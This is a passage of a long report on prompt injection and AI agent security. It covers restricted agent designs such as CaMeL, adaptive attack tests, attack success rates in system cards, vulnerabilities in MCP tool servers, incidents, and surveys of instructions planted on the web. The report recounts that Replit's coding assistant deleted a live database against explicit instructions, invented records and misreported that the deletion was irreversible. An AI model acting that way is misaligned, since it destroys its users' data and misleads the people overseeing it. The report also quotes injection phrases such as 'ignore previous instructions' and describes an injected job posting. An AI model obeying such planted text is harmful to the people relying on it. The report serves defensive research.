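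The danger is greater if the user asks the assistant to send the schedule to whoever requested it by email this morning. The recipient's address then comes from outside text too, and a misled reader could return the attacker's address. The program would then send the schedule to the wrong person, even though its structure had not changed.

CaMeL deals with this by labelling each value with its source and with who may read it. `summary` inherits the labels of the calendar events. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. If the rules say that calendar events may go only to colleagues, the software can refuse to send `summary` to an unknown address or ask the user first.

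According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. With the defence, the agent therefore lost about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise do. It also used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive. To use CaMeL in an existing agent, developers would have to rebuild the agent around the new design.

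### Agents with narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend limiting what agents can do so that untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to varying degrees, including the one CaMeL uses.

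| Design | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't use one result to choose its next step |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses all its tool calls before it reads outside text | The plan can't change, and an attacker can still alter what goes into an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Most of the detail in the documents |
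| Dual model | The model with tools handles outside text only by name, and another model reads it | The model with tools can't react to what the text contains |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program first, as in CaMeL | Tasks that nobody can plan in advance |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Details of the request that the reply might need |

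In the recruiter's system, the map-reduce design would have a separate model read each CV and return only a score. A candidate who hides an instruction in their CV could still raise their own score and get an undeserved interview, but could not do the more serious harm of lowering other candidates' scores or making the system email their CVs to a stranger. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support their designs with ten worked examples rather than attack tests, so there are no success rates to compare with CaMeL's.

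The action selector is safe for the same reason as the list of permitted columns that solves SQL's sorting problem. The design works well for a customer service chatbot with a few standard replies, but much less well for an agent that has to find out why a program crashes, because each result determines what the agent should try next.

People who connect tools without redesigning an agent can follow a rougher rule. Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these in any session that doesn't require human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security as saying that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two. For instance, an agent that can delete files can do a lot of harm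 without sending anything out.

### Rules on the flow of data

A database can also keep dangerous text from reaching the model. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) argue that companies should be able to set rules for how data flows through a system and have the database enforce them for every agent. Application programmers then wouldn't have to remember the rules, just as programmers at Google don't have to remember to use placeholders.

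Their rule for prompt injection labels every database row by whether someone has checked its contents. Text from users and agents starts out unchecked. When an agent sends a query, the database rewrites it to leave out any result that depends on an unchecked row. The agent can send any query, whereas some of the designs above limit it to queries that a developer wrote in advance.

Software can check that a price is a number, but it can't check that a product description contains no instruction in any wording. So an agent that summarises customer reviews would have to wait for someone to approve each one, or work without them. If a filter approves the reviews automatically, the system has all the filter's weaknesses.

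Summers and colleagues found that another rule, which drops results that are based on too few records, added almost no delay to most database queries. They did not test the prompt injection rule against attackers or measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under it.

### Tests of the outer defences

The outer defences have had far less adversarial testing than those that Nasr and colleagues broke. Narisetty and colleagues compare seven outer defences, including CaMeL, and point out that most of the published results come from fixed attacks. StruQ and the filters also earned their good reputations against fixed attacks. A firm rule in ordinary software should be harder to beat than a filter, because the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or find a fault in the rule, but this still needs to be tested.

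They therefore ran their own adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. A rule might allow payments only to certain accounts. Ordinary software does the checking, but a language model writes the rules and can relax them as the work proceeds. The researchers designed an attack to make that model relax the rules too far. They ran each test three times on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

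| AgentDojo application | Attacks succeed, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent cut successful attacks to about a sixth, and the adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. The office tasks contribute nothing to this result, because the small model did not follow the planted instructions there even without a defence. The researchers suspect that the changes meant to fool the rule-writing model made the attack less effective against the agent itself. They tested one defence with one handwritten attack, while Nasr and colleagues used automated searches and hundreds of people, so a more determined attacker might still break Progent.

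With Progent, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 45% to about 27% under the standard attack and 26% under the adaptive one, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Some attacks may have failed only because the agent was doing less. That can't explain the banking results, where the agent completed 31.9% of tasks both with and without Progent while successful attacks fell from 19.0% to 1.9%. The Progent paper had reported similarly low attack success rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, in adaptive tests with GPT-4o, a stronger model.

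Narisetty and colleagues also mention tests of Progent and CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Both defences sometimes blocked legitimate work, and choosing the right rules for a task was difficult. A company that turns off such a defence because it blocks too much loses its protection.

### Success rates for recent models

Models have become much better at ignoring planted instructions. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario worked 99.8% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. More recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic have much lower rates, although they were measured with different tests.

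The OpenAI figures below are from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). The Opus 5 figures are from Anthropic's system card for that model, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The Opus 4.6 figures are from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own automated attacker | 1 | 3.77% |
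| GPT-6 Astra | Same | 1 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks collected by Gray Swan | Up to 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Same | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Not stated | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | Up to 200 | 78.6% |

Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI systems. OpenAI and Anthropic may have used different versions of its test, so the table doesn't prove that Opus 5 is safer than GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in a test, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

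GPT-6 Astra improved far more on OpenAI's own test than on Gray Swan's. In OpenAI's test, the success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 18. If we treat Gray Swan's 15 attempts as independent, the success rate per attempt in its test fell from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of three or four. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and also used GPT-Red in its test. This probably explains part of the difference, because a model should do best against the kind of attacker it was trained against.

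Gray Swan's attacks avoid that problem, but they came from competitions in the first half of 2026, before GPT-6 Astra was released, so nobody had designed them to defeat it. StruQ and MetaSecAlign also scored well at first, so a good score against old attacks is encouraging but not conclusive.

Even a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent is immune. If the 129 browser scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, Opus 5 could be vulnerable to 2.3% of them and still have about a one in 20 chance of passing every test. Results also depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen.

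Extra safeguards can make a large difference, but they don't stop every attack. For Opus 4.5 working in a browser, they reduced the success rate of Anthropic's internal attacker from 8.0% to 1.4%. For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, they reduced the attack success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### Why 1% per attempt is not safe

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and doesn't affect the others, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

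```
1 - (1 - p)^n

p = 1%, n = 10:     1 - 0.99^10   = 10%
p = 1%, n = 69:     1 - 0.99^69   = 50%
p = 1%, n = 100:    1 - 0.99^100  = 63%
p = 1%, n = 500:    1 - 0.99^500  = 99%
```

Real attempts are not independent. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Opus 4.5 in an adaptive test, where attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The gap most likely arose because some scenarios were much harder than others. The attacker would have succeeded quickly in the easy ones, so most later attempts would have gone into scenarios where the model rarely failed. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

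The calculation is simpler for an attacker who sends the same message to many people. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.21%, a million messages would produce 2,100 successes on average, even if some people's agents were much easier to mislead than others. This assumes every message reaches an agent and is as effective as the attacks in OpenAI's test. Spammers already send messages on that scale, so a very low success rate can still be profitable.

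David C recommends recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the failures could give early warning. This is good advice, but an attacker can subscribe to the same assistant and practise on their own account. The victim would then see only the version that worked. Practice doesn't help against a correctly parameterised login form, because the database treats whatever the attacker enters as data and never runs it as SQL.

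### Firm limits and remaining gaps

CaMeL offers the strongest guarantee available, which is that someone who controls only outside text can't add an action to the program. Training, marking and filtering make a successful attack less likely but give no such guarantee. Damianakis and Psounis note that even guarantees like CaMeL's don't stop the model itself from confusing instructions with data.

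CaMeL's guarantee also depends on correct labels. Most systems trust whatever the user types, but users sometimes paste in text from a web page without reading all of it. If that text contains an attacker's instructions, the software will treat them as the user's. Narisetty and colleagues describe a similar problem in FIDES, another defence that labels data. FIDES trusts any data that a developer forgets to label, which is an unsafe default.

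An attacker may also learn secrets without triggering a forbidden action. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. One can work when private data determines whether an error stops the program early. An attacker who can see whether the next step happened learns one small fact, and can repeat the attack to learn more. SQL injection can reveal an administrator's password in much the same way, through the order of products on a page.

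The defences that control an agent's actions do not protect what it writes. A planted instruction can make an assistant summarise a contract wrongly without using any forbidden tool, and a reader who trusts the summary may sign the contract. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such harms from its aims. They will matter more as people rely on summaries without opening the originals.

Some useful tasks also require outside text to determine an action. A user might ask an assistant to read her email and add any meeting requests to her calendar. This is fairly safe if the assistant can only add meetings, because the worst result is a false meeting. But if she asks it to deal with whatever her customers need, no one can write the program before the emails arrive.

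The usual answer is to ask the user to approve each important action. This works only while users read the requests carefully, and people who approve dozens a day tend to stop doing so. Fogel says lists of pre-approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker needed were already on the list. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem in the field and say nobody has a principled way to tell which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

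## What do vulnerability records and incidents show about agents so far?

Most published flaws in tool servers are ordinary coding errors that programmers already know how to fix. In scans of live servers, a more common problem is that anyone can connect without logging in. Prompt injection barely appears in vulnerability catalogues, but the catalogues are badly suited to recording it, so the low count doesn't mean it is rare.

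### Old flaws in new tool servers

Anthropic's tool server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, had two typical coding flaws. It passed some of its tools' inputs straight to the Git command line, so anyone who controlled an input could add commands. It also did not properly check requested paths, so even if an owner had restricted it to one project folder, a path such as `../another-repo` could lead it outside that folder (path traversal). *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes both flaws, which Anthropic fixed in December 2025.

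An attacker could exploit the command flaw through prompt injection, by getting the model to call the tool with a harmful input. But Anthropic could fix the flaw without solving prompt injection, because the server only had to check its inputs, like any other program.

He and colleagues searched the CVE list for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that contained "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol". They found 119, or 108 after removing duplicates and invalid entries. Two-thirds of the 108 were unrelated to the protocol and matched only because the same initials are used in fields such as chip packaging and Linux drivers. The researchers also dropped records that were incomplete or mentioned the protocol only in passing, which left 24. Seven were command injection, five were path traversal and four let an attacker run code in other ways. The researchers did not list SQL injection among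 the types.

Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues counted 95 MCP records for 2025 in *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Trend Micro. The set compiled by He and colleagues has only 17 for that year. Trend Micro searched by keyword and then used a language model to decide which records belonged. This may have let in some irrelevant records, since seven of its 102 MCP records apparently date from before 2024, and Anthropic released the protocol in November 2024. The set from He and colleagues may be missing some relevant records. They checked a sample of the records they had excluded, but this could not reveal relevant ones that never mentioned the protocol by name.

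The share of records rated high or critical was also larger in He and colleagues' set (21 of 24, or 88%) than in Trend Micro's set of MCP records (38%). Trend Micro seems to have included records with no severity score in its total, which would lower its percentage.

MCP records are a small part of the 6,086 AI-related records that Girnus and colleagues found for 2018 to 2025. More than half concern graphics processors and related software, and only 363 concern agents. Agent records rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025, while all CVE records grew by about 18%. As with SQL injection, more systems and more searching for flaws could explain the rise.

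Girnus and colleagues report that over 60% of MCP flaws involve command or code injection. However, only 664 of the 6,086 AI-related records have a CWE label, so this percentage may be based on few cases. SQL injection is not among the ten most common labels. The tenth has 19 records, so SQL injection accounts for at most 19, or 3% of the labelled records, compared with almost 10% of all records in MITRE's 2025 data. One likely reason is that much AI software, such as graphics drivers, doesn't use an SQL database.

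*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) comes closer to measuring prevalence than these counts do. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers from the public MCP registry, and the scanner flagged possible command injection in 1.06% of them. Kraishan then checked 42 of the flagged cases by hand and judged only seven to be real, which lowers the estimate to 0.18%, or about 25 servers. This estimate is imprecise because it is based on only seven confirmed cases, and the scan covered at most 40 files per project. Still, it suggests that command injection, the most common flaw in He and colleagues' records, is unusual among registered servers.

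Path errors may be more widespread. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) lists them in more than 20 open-source tool servers, including servers for email, notebooks and office documents.

SQL injection was also among the 68 flaws that Padilla (2026) reported in *Exposed by Design* after testing 414 live, internet-facing tool servers in July 2026. Padilla confirmed the SQL injection from differences in the size of the server's responses, without keeping any data. The evidence for another finding is weaker. Padilla asked a server to fetch the internal address that holds a cloud machine's credentials, as in the Capital One theft, and the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to contact the address, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained the credentials.

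### Servers without a login

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used two search engines for internet-connected machines to find possible MCP tool servers, then sent each one the protocol's opening message. Of the 7,973 that gave a valid reply, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without logging in.

Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations and did not seem to hold sensitive data, so the share of servers without a login is much higher than the share with something worth stealing. But one server, meant only for internal use, was connected to a company's customer database. Anyone who found it could look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

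Padilla reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. A server without OAuth may still restrict access in another way. In Zhou and colleagues' survey, about 70% of servers would have counted as lacking OAuth, including the 29% that used a fixed key or token instead.

Kraishan's scanner flagged missing authentication in 9.57% of registered servers, or about 6.8% after correction for false alarms. This is far below 40%, probably because many registered servers run only on the user's own computer and accept no outside connections. The corrected figure is still almost 40 times the corrected figure for command injection. Yet only two of He and colleagues' 24 records concern unauthorised access, while seven concern command injection. Counting only CVE records would therefore wrongly suggest that command injection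 is the more common problem.

The protocol may be part of the cause. Its first version, designed mainly for local use, did not require remote servers to check who was connecting. A revision in March 2025 added rules for OAuth, but Padilla notes that servers may still leave it out.

Servers that do use OAuth often implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of these flaws could let an attacker take over an account or read private information. The researchers had to leave out any of the survey's 2,428 OAuth servers that they could not fully test, so the 119 are not a random sample. The excluded servers included 316 with strict company access controls, which may be better protected.

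Excessive permissions are harder to count because a scanner can't determine how much access a server needs. Padilla found 687 tools that could run operating system commands without any access controls. Some may have been meant to run commands, but an attacker who reaches one can do whatever the server's account allows. Kraishan searched source code for overly broad permissions and checked 42 of the flagged cases, but only 10 were real.

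Many tool servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one scan, 41.6% were gone three days later, including nine with critical flaws. Their owners may have switched them off, moved them or closed them to outsiders, so a later scan could find fewer exposed servers even if nobody had fixed any code.

### Why prompt injection has so few records

In mid-November 2026, CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a catalogue page from Luxembourg's computer security response centre, linked to 29 CVE records under CWE-1427. A month earlier, GCVE's copy of the entry linked to 19. The two pages come from different databases, but at least seven of the 29 records were new since the earlier copy. SQL injection has about a thousand times as many records, but they have accumulated over a much longer period, since MITRE received the proposal for CWE-1427 only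 in June 2024.

The records under CWE-1427 mostly concern software that customers install themselves. These customers can use a CVE record to find out which version contains the fix. When a company fixes an assistant that runs on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, so the company often doesn't request a record. Zhou and colleagues' study of live services shows how few flaws may get records, although it concerned logins and not prompt injection. They found 325 flaws in OAuth servers, but the whole study had produced only nine CVE numbers by publication. One number can cover several flaws, and more numbers may follow, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

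A search for CWE-1427, the class for prompt injection, can miss the attacks that matter most for agents because they may be recorded under other classes. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches prompt injection to five CWE classes, including those for SQL injection and cross-site scripting. MITRE warns in its guidance for CWE-1427, reproduced by CIRCL, that indirect prompt injection may belong in a different class. The search would also miss the flaw in Anthropic's Git server, which He and colleagues class as command injection even though prompt injection could trigger it.

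A user can create a weakness by connecting tools that are each secure. Because no single tool is faulty, there is no line of code to correct and no version number to put in a CVE record.

The prompt injections that get records often involve a missing safeguard around the model. In Vibe-Trading, an open-source trading agent, instructions in a web page could make the agent run commands with full control of the machine. The program didn't limit commands to an approved list or ask the user before running them. Developers can add both protections without training the model to ignore planted instructions. CWE-1427 leaves out many prompt injections, and many of the recorded ones can be at least partly fixed in ordinary code.

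### How a prompt becomes a harmful query

An agent can make a database vulnerable again even if the programmer never joins strings. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes experiments by Pedro and colleagues on chatbots that answer questions from a database. The chatbots used LangChain, a popular library for building applications around language models. LangChain prompted the model to turn a visitor's question into SQL, extracted the query from the answer and ran it.

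The visitor could simply ask the chatbot to dump the contents of the users table, and the model would write:

```
SELECT * FROM users
```

This attack needs no quotation marks, comments or knowledge of SQL. A parameterised query does not prevent it, because placeholders protect the structure of a command that a programmer has written. Here the model writes the whole command after reading the attacker's text. The chatbot's database account could read every table and run any type of statement, so the database's permissions did not block the command.

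Pedro and colleagues also showed an indirect version. The attacker adds a job posting that contains an instruction to ignore everything else and answer that there are no job postings. When another visitor asks about vacancies, the database returns the right rows, but the chatbot follows the instruction in one of them and answers that there are none.

Some developers try to prevent harmful queries by telling the model never to delete or change anything. According to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, attackers could get around such instructions with prompt injection. A firmer defence is to give the chatbot a database account that can only read certain tables. For a shop's chatbot, a developer could go further and replace the tool that runs any query with one that runs only this:

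```
SELECT id, status FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = ?
```

The program would fill in the logged-in customer's number instead of letting the model choose it, so the worst a visitor could do with this tool is look up their own orders. This has the same drawback as the restricted agent designs described earlier, because the chatbot can no longer answer questions the developer did not foresee. Neither defence would stop the false job posting, which only changes what the model writes.

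These experiments show that the attack works, but not how many chatbots are vulnerable to it. Even testing a single chatbot may not establish whether it is vulnerable. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a ticket application and tried to make its agent fetch addresses it should not have been able to reach. They tested seven models in five scenarios and found that some models were substantially more susceptible than others. A company could therefore make the same application easier or harder to attack by switching models, without changing the flawed code.

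### Incidents and demonstrations

OWASP's 2025 review of agent security mostly listed plausible threats. The 2026 edition could cite CVE records, company notices and breach reports for nearly every category, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. That article describes the Replit, postmark-mcp and LiteLLM cases in the table below. The table also includes the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found, and flaws that Amazon and GitLab described in CVE records for their own products.

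| Case | How it began | What was within reach | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | An agent's own error | A live database | The agent deleted the database |
| postmark-mcp | Malicious code in an update | Data available to the tool server | Number of victims unknown |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A stolen publishing token | Computers that installed the update | Nearly 47,000 downloads, number of victims unknown |
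| Internal customer database | No login | More than 5,000 customer records | No theft reported |
| Amazon's agent tools, August 2026 | A prompt that could bypass the user's consent | The computer running the agent | No attack reported |
| GitLab, October 2026 | Text inserted into an agent's instructions | Commands that would appear to come from other users | No attack reported |

Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a production database and invented thousands of records, despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It also wrongly claimed that nobody could undo the deletion, so the loss may not have been permanent. No attacker was involved, but OWASP includes the case because an attacker could have used the same permissions through prompt injection. An assistant with read-only access could not have deleted the database, whatever caused the error.

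The first fifteen versions of the postmark-mcp package, a tool server, were legitimate. Its publisher then added one line that secretly sent data out. An owner who inspected the first version would have found nothing wrong, and Kraishan's census suggests that later changes are easy to miss. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Most probably moved for innocent reasons, such as a cheaper hosting company. But the protocol does not notify existing users of such a move, and the registry keeps no record of changes to the tools themselves.

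LiteLLM connects many agent frameworks to language models. Help Net Security reports that an automated attack program stole the token LiteLLM's developers used to publish updates, then released two versions of LiteLLM containing a backdoor. These versions were available for three hours and were downloaded nearly 47,000 times. Automated systems probably made some of those downloads, so the number of affected organisations could be much smaller.

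As Help Net Security describes them, none of these three cases began with a prompt injection, which fits poorly with the article's headline. According to the article, OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk, but this is a judgement about how attacks could work and doesn't measure how often they happened.

The flaws at Amazon and GitLab did involve prompt injection, and both companies fixed them with software updates. One of Amazon's tools asked the user for consent before running Python code for an agent, but a crafted prompt could send the request through a second tool with a setting that turned off the consent question. In October, Amazon disclosed that another prompt could turn off the feature that hid passwords and keys. It released new versions to fix both flaws and told customers to replace any credentials that might have leaked. GitLab's flaw let a logged-in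 user add text to another user's agent instructions under certain conditions. A GitLab employee found it, and the company released patches.

User approval and lists of approved commands can therefore have ordinary bugs of their own. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, that let an attacker change the environment in which commands ran. A normally harmless command such as `git branch` could then do harm, and Cursor ran it without asking the user because it was on the approved list.

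The number of security notices is an uncertain guide to which products are safest. In OWASP's survey of 53 agent projects, the workflow program n8n had the most notices (57), followed by Anthropic's Claude Code (22). Both are widely used, and a maker that looks hard for flaws and publishes every one will have more notices than a careless maker. Some projects also release new versions at least daily, which makes it hard for customers to check which flaws affect them.

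Researchers have demonstrated far more serious prompt injections than these notices describe. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies and incidents involving widely used systems such as ChatGPT and Google Assistant. They divide an attack into seven possible stages, including planting the instruction, storing it in the assistant's memory and spreading it to other users. They conclude that attacks have grown from about three stages to five in three years. The abstract gives a count of at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, while the introduction gives at least 15. Either count shows that complex attacks are possible, but the review mixes laboratory work with real incidents, so it can't show how often criminals use them.

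Brodt and colleagues also argue that the comparison with SQL injection makes prompt injection seem milder than it is, because SQL injection usually harms only the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application can reach. This warning is useful for agents with many tools, but it understates what SQL injection can do. In the Heartland breach, for example, attackers got from a web form to a separate payment network.

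### Instructions planted on the web

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for almost 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found 27,860 matches, many of them in articles and tutorials about the attack. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Only one website in 87,000 had any.

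Website operators had placed 81% of the instructions on their own sites, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. Visitors' comments and posts accounted for less than 2%. The most common instruction was to return random numbers. In a slightly larger set that included results from two other search services, about 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify those systems, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Many of these operators were defending their sites against unwanted automated visitors, even though the instructions work against the wishes of the person using the model.

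The instructions were also not very effective. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 tests in which 13 models had to summarise pages containing the instructions. The models obeyed in at most 8% of tests, and the highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. When the page kept its original structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. But the models only had to write summaries, so the tests don't show what an agent with access to files or email would have done.

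Google ran a similar search on several monthly versions of the same archive. It looked for known phrases, had its Gemini model judge the purpose of each match, and then had people check the results. It found many pranks and attempts to promote businesses or keep AI systems away. One instruction sent AI readers to a page that never finished loading. A small number were meant to steal data, and several told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought these were mostly experiments or pranks by individual website owners and unlikely to succeed.

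Google's count for its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no totals, so this could mean a rise from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of each monthly archive, which varies between two and three billion pages. The increase is a reason to keep measuring, but a comparison of two dates without totals is weak evidence of a trend.

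Both searches look mainly for familiar phrases, so they can miss an instruction worded in a new way. They also cover only part of what agents read. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, including mailboxes and shared company documents. An attacker targeting a particular person's assistant would more likely send an email than put up a web page and hope the assistant visits it.

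Zhang and colleagues found hidden instructions in roughly 700 résumés per million, almost 90 times the rate for web pages. The ratio is approximate because the two studies used different detection methods. The difference suggests that planted instructions are more common where the writer expects a model to make a decision. A job applicant has a clear reason to plant one, while the owner of an ordinary web page usually doesn't know which agents will read it or what they can do. Email may be closer to résumés than to the open web, but only the companies that run mail services and assistants have the data to check.

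## Will agent weaknesses follow the earlier curves?

Coding flaws and missing logins in tool servers will probably follow the earlier curves, but faster, because their fixes are known and the servers are multiplying quickly. Prompt injection is harder to predict. It has no complete fix, but a few companies can update the most widely used models for all their customers at once, which nobody could do for websites.

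### Published predictions

David C warned in December 2025 that a wave of breaches like the one from SQL injection may follow if developers build AI into most applications without planning for prompt injection. He gave no date for it, but he put the peak of SQL injection attacks around 2010, about twelve years after rain.forest.puppy's article. The same delay would put the peak for prompt injection, named in 2022, around 2034. It could come sooner because agents are spreading very fast.

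In April, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. It also expects 15% to have at least one major incident a year by 2029, up from 3%. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of companies' incident response work in 2028 will concern custom-built AI applications. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reports an older Gartner forecast that a quarter of corporate breaches will come from abuse of AI agents by 2028.

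The April forecast implies that the share of applications with a major incident will grow fivefold, on top of any growth in the number of applications. Gartner's announcement doesn't define minor or major incidents or explain how Gartner reached the numbers, so it will be hard to tell in 2029 whether the forecast was right.

Others expect better models to contain the problem, and their best evidence comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three latest models when an automated check reviewed their actions. Without the check, the models still resisted all but 0.09% of attempts on average, or about two in 2,160 if every model faced all 720. Attacks on OpenAI's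 GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's own automated reviewer was on.

The attacks had been tuned against an older Anthropic model, and nobody adapted them to the newer ones. As with StruQ, a good result against fixed attacks may not last. Narisetty and colleagues were more hopeful about tighter designs, but those designs had made agents less useful.

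### How fast agents are spreading

Estimates of growth vary widely. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of large organisations were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation* counts more than 1.1 million public projects that import a software development kit for language models. Gartner (2026) forecasts that the average Fortune 500 company will have more than 150,000 agents by 2028.

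The last column of the table converts each change into the growth rate g from the debt model.

| Measure | Change | g |
|---|---|---|
| Large organisations scaling up agents (McKinsey) | 27% to 40% in a year | 0.4 |
| Public projects that import a language-model kit (GitHub) | Up 178% in a year | 1.0 |
| Monthly downloads of MCP software kits | 97 million in December 2025 to over 400 million in July 2026 | 2.2 |
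| Agents per Fortune 500 company (Gartner forecast) | Under 15 in 2025 to over 150,000 in 2028 | 3.1 |

The download figures come from Model Context Protocol (2025) and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Repeated automated downloads probably inflate them, so the number of servers would be a better measure, but the available counts don't match. Model Context Protocol reported 10,000 active servers in December 2025, while Padilla cites a count by Censys, which scans the internet, of more than 21,000 publicly accessible servers by May 2026. Some of the difference may come from how the servers were counted.

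If g is 1 and tool servers last two years on average, about 78% of the servers in use would be less than a year old. Their overall security would then depend mainly on how people set up new servers, and much less on repairs to old ones. Cameras stay in use for a decade, so their security depends mainly on repairs to old ones.

### Logins are still optional

Every version of the Model Context Protocol since its launch has tightened the authentication rules. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) lists the changes.

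| Version | Login rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | Protection against malicious servers that try to obtain login tokens meant for other services |
| November 2025 | A new recommended way for applications to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | Applications must check which login service a response came from |

These rules describe how a login should work if a server has one. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July version, still makes authorization optional and says only that remote servers that support it "should" follow the rules. Making it optional makes sense for a server that runs only on its user's own computer, but it also lets a developer put a company database online without a login and still comply with the standard.

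Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) shifts the work of enforcing security from the protocol to developers. For example, the protocol used to keep a session open between the application and the server, but now the server handles each request separately. The MCP release notes recommend that a server that needs to remember something issue an identifier, which the model passes back with its next request. If the model can see the identifier, a planted instruction might make the model reveal it, so the developer has to check that each identifier belongs to the user presenting it.

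Zhou and colleagues found in May 2026 that about 41% of live remote servers had no login. Aleinikov (2026), in *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)*, puts the figure at 53% of 8,774 remote servers in December. Aleinikov, an engineer writing on a personal blog, used data from a directory of tool servers, so the samples are not comparable and the increase may not be real. Neither figure separates new servers from old ones, so we can't tell from them whether the newer rules are working.

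### Permission prompts and automated checks

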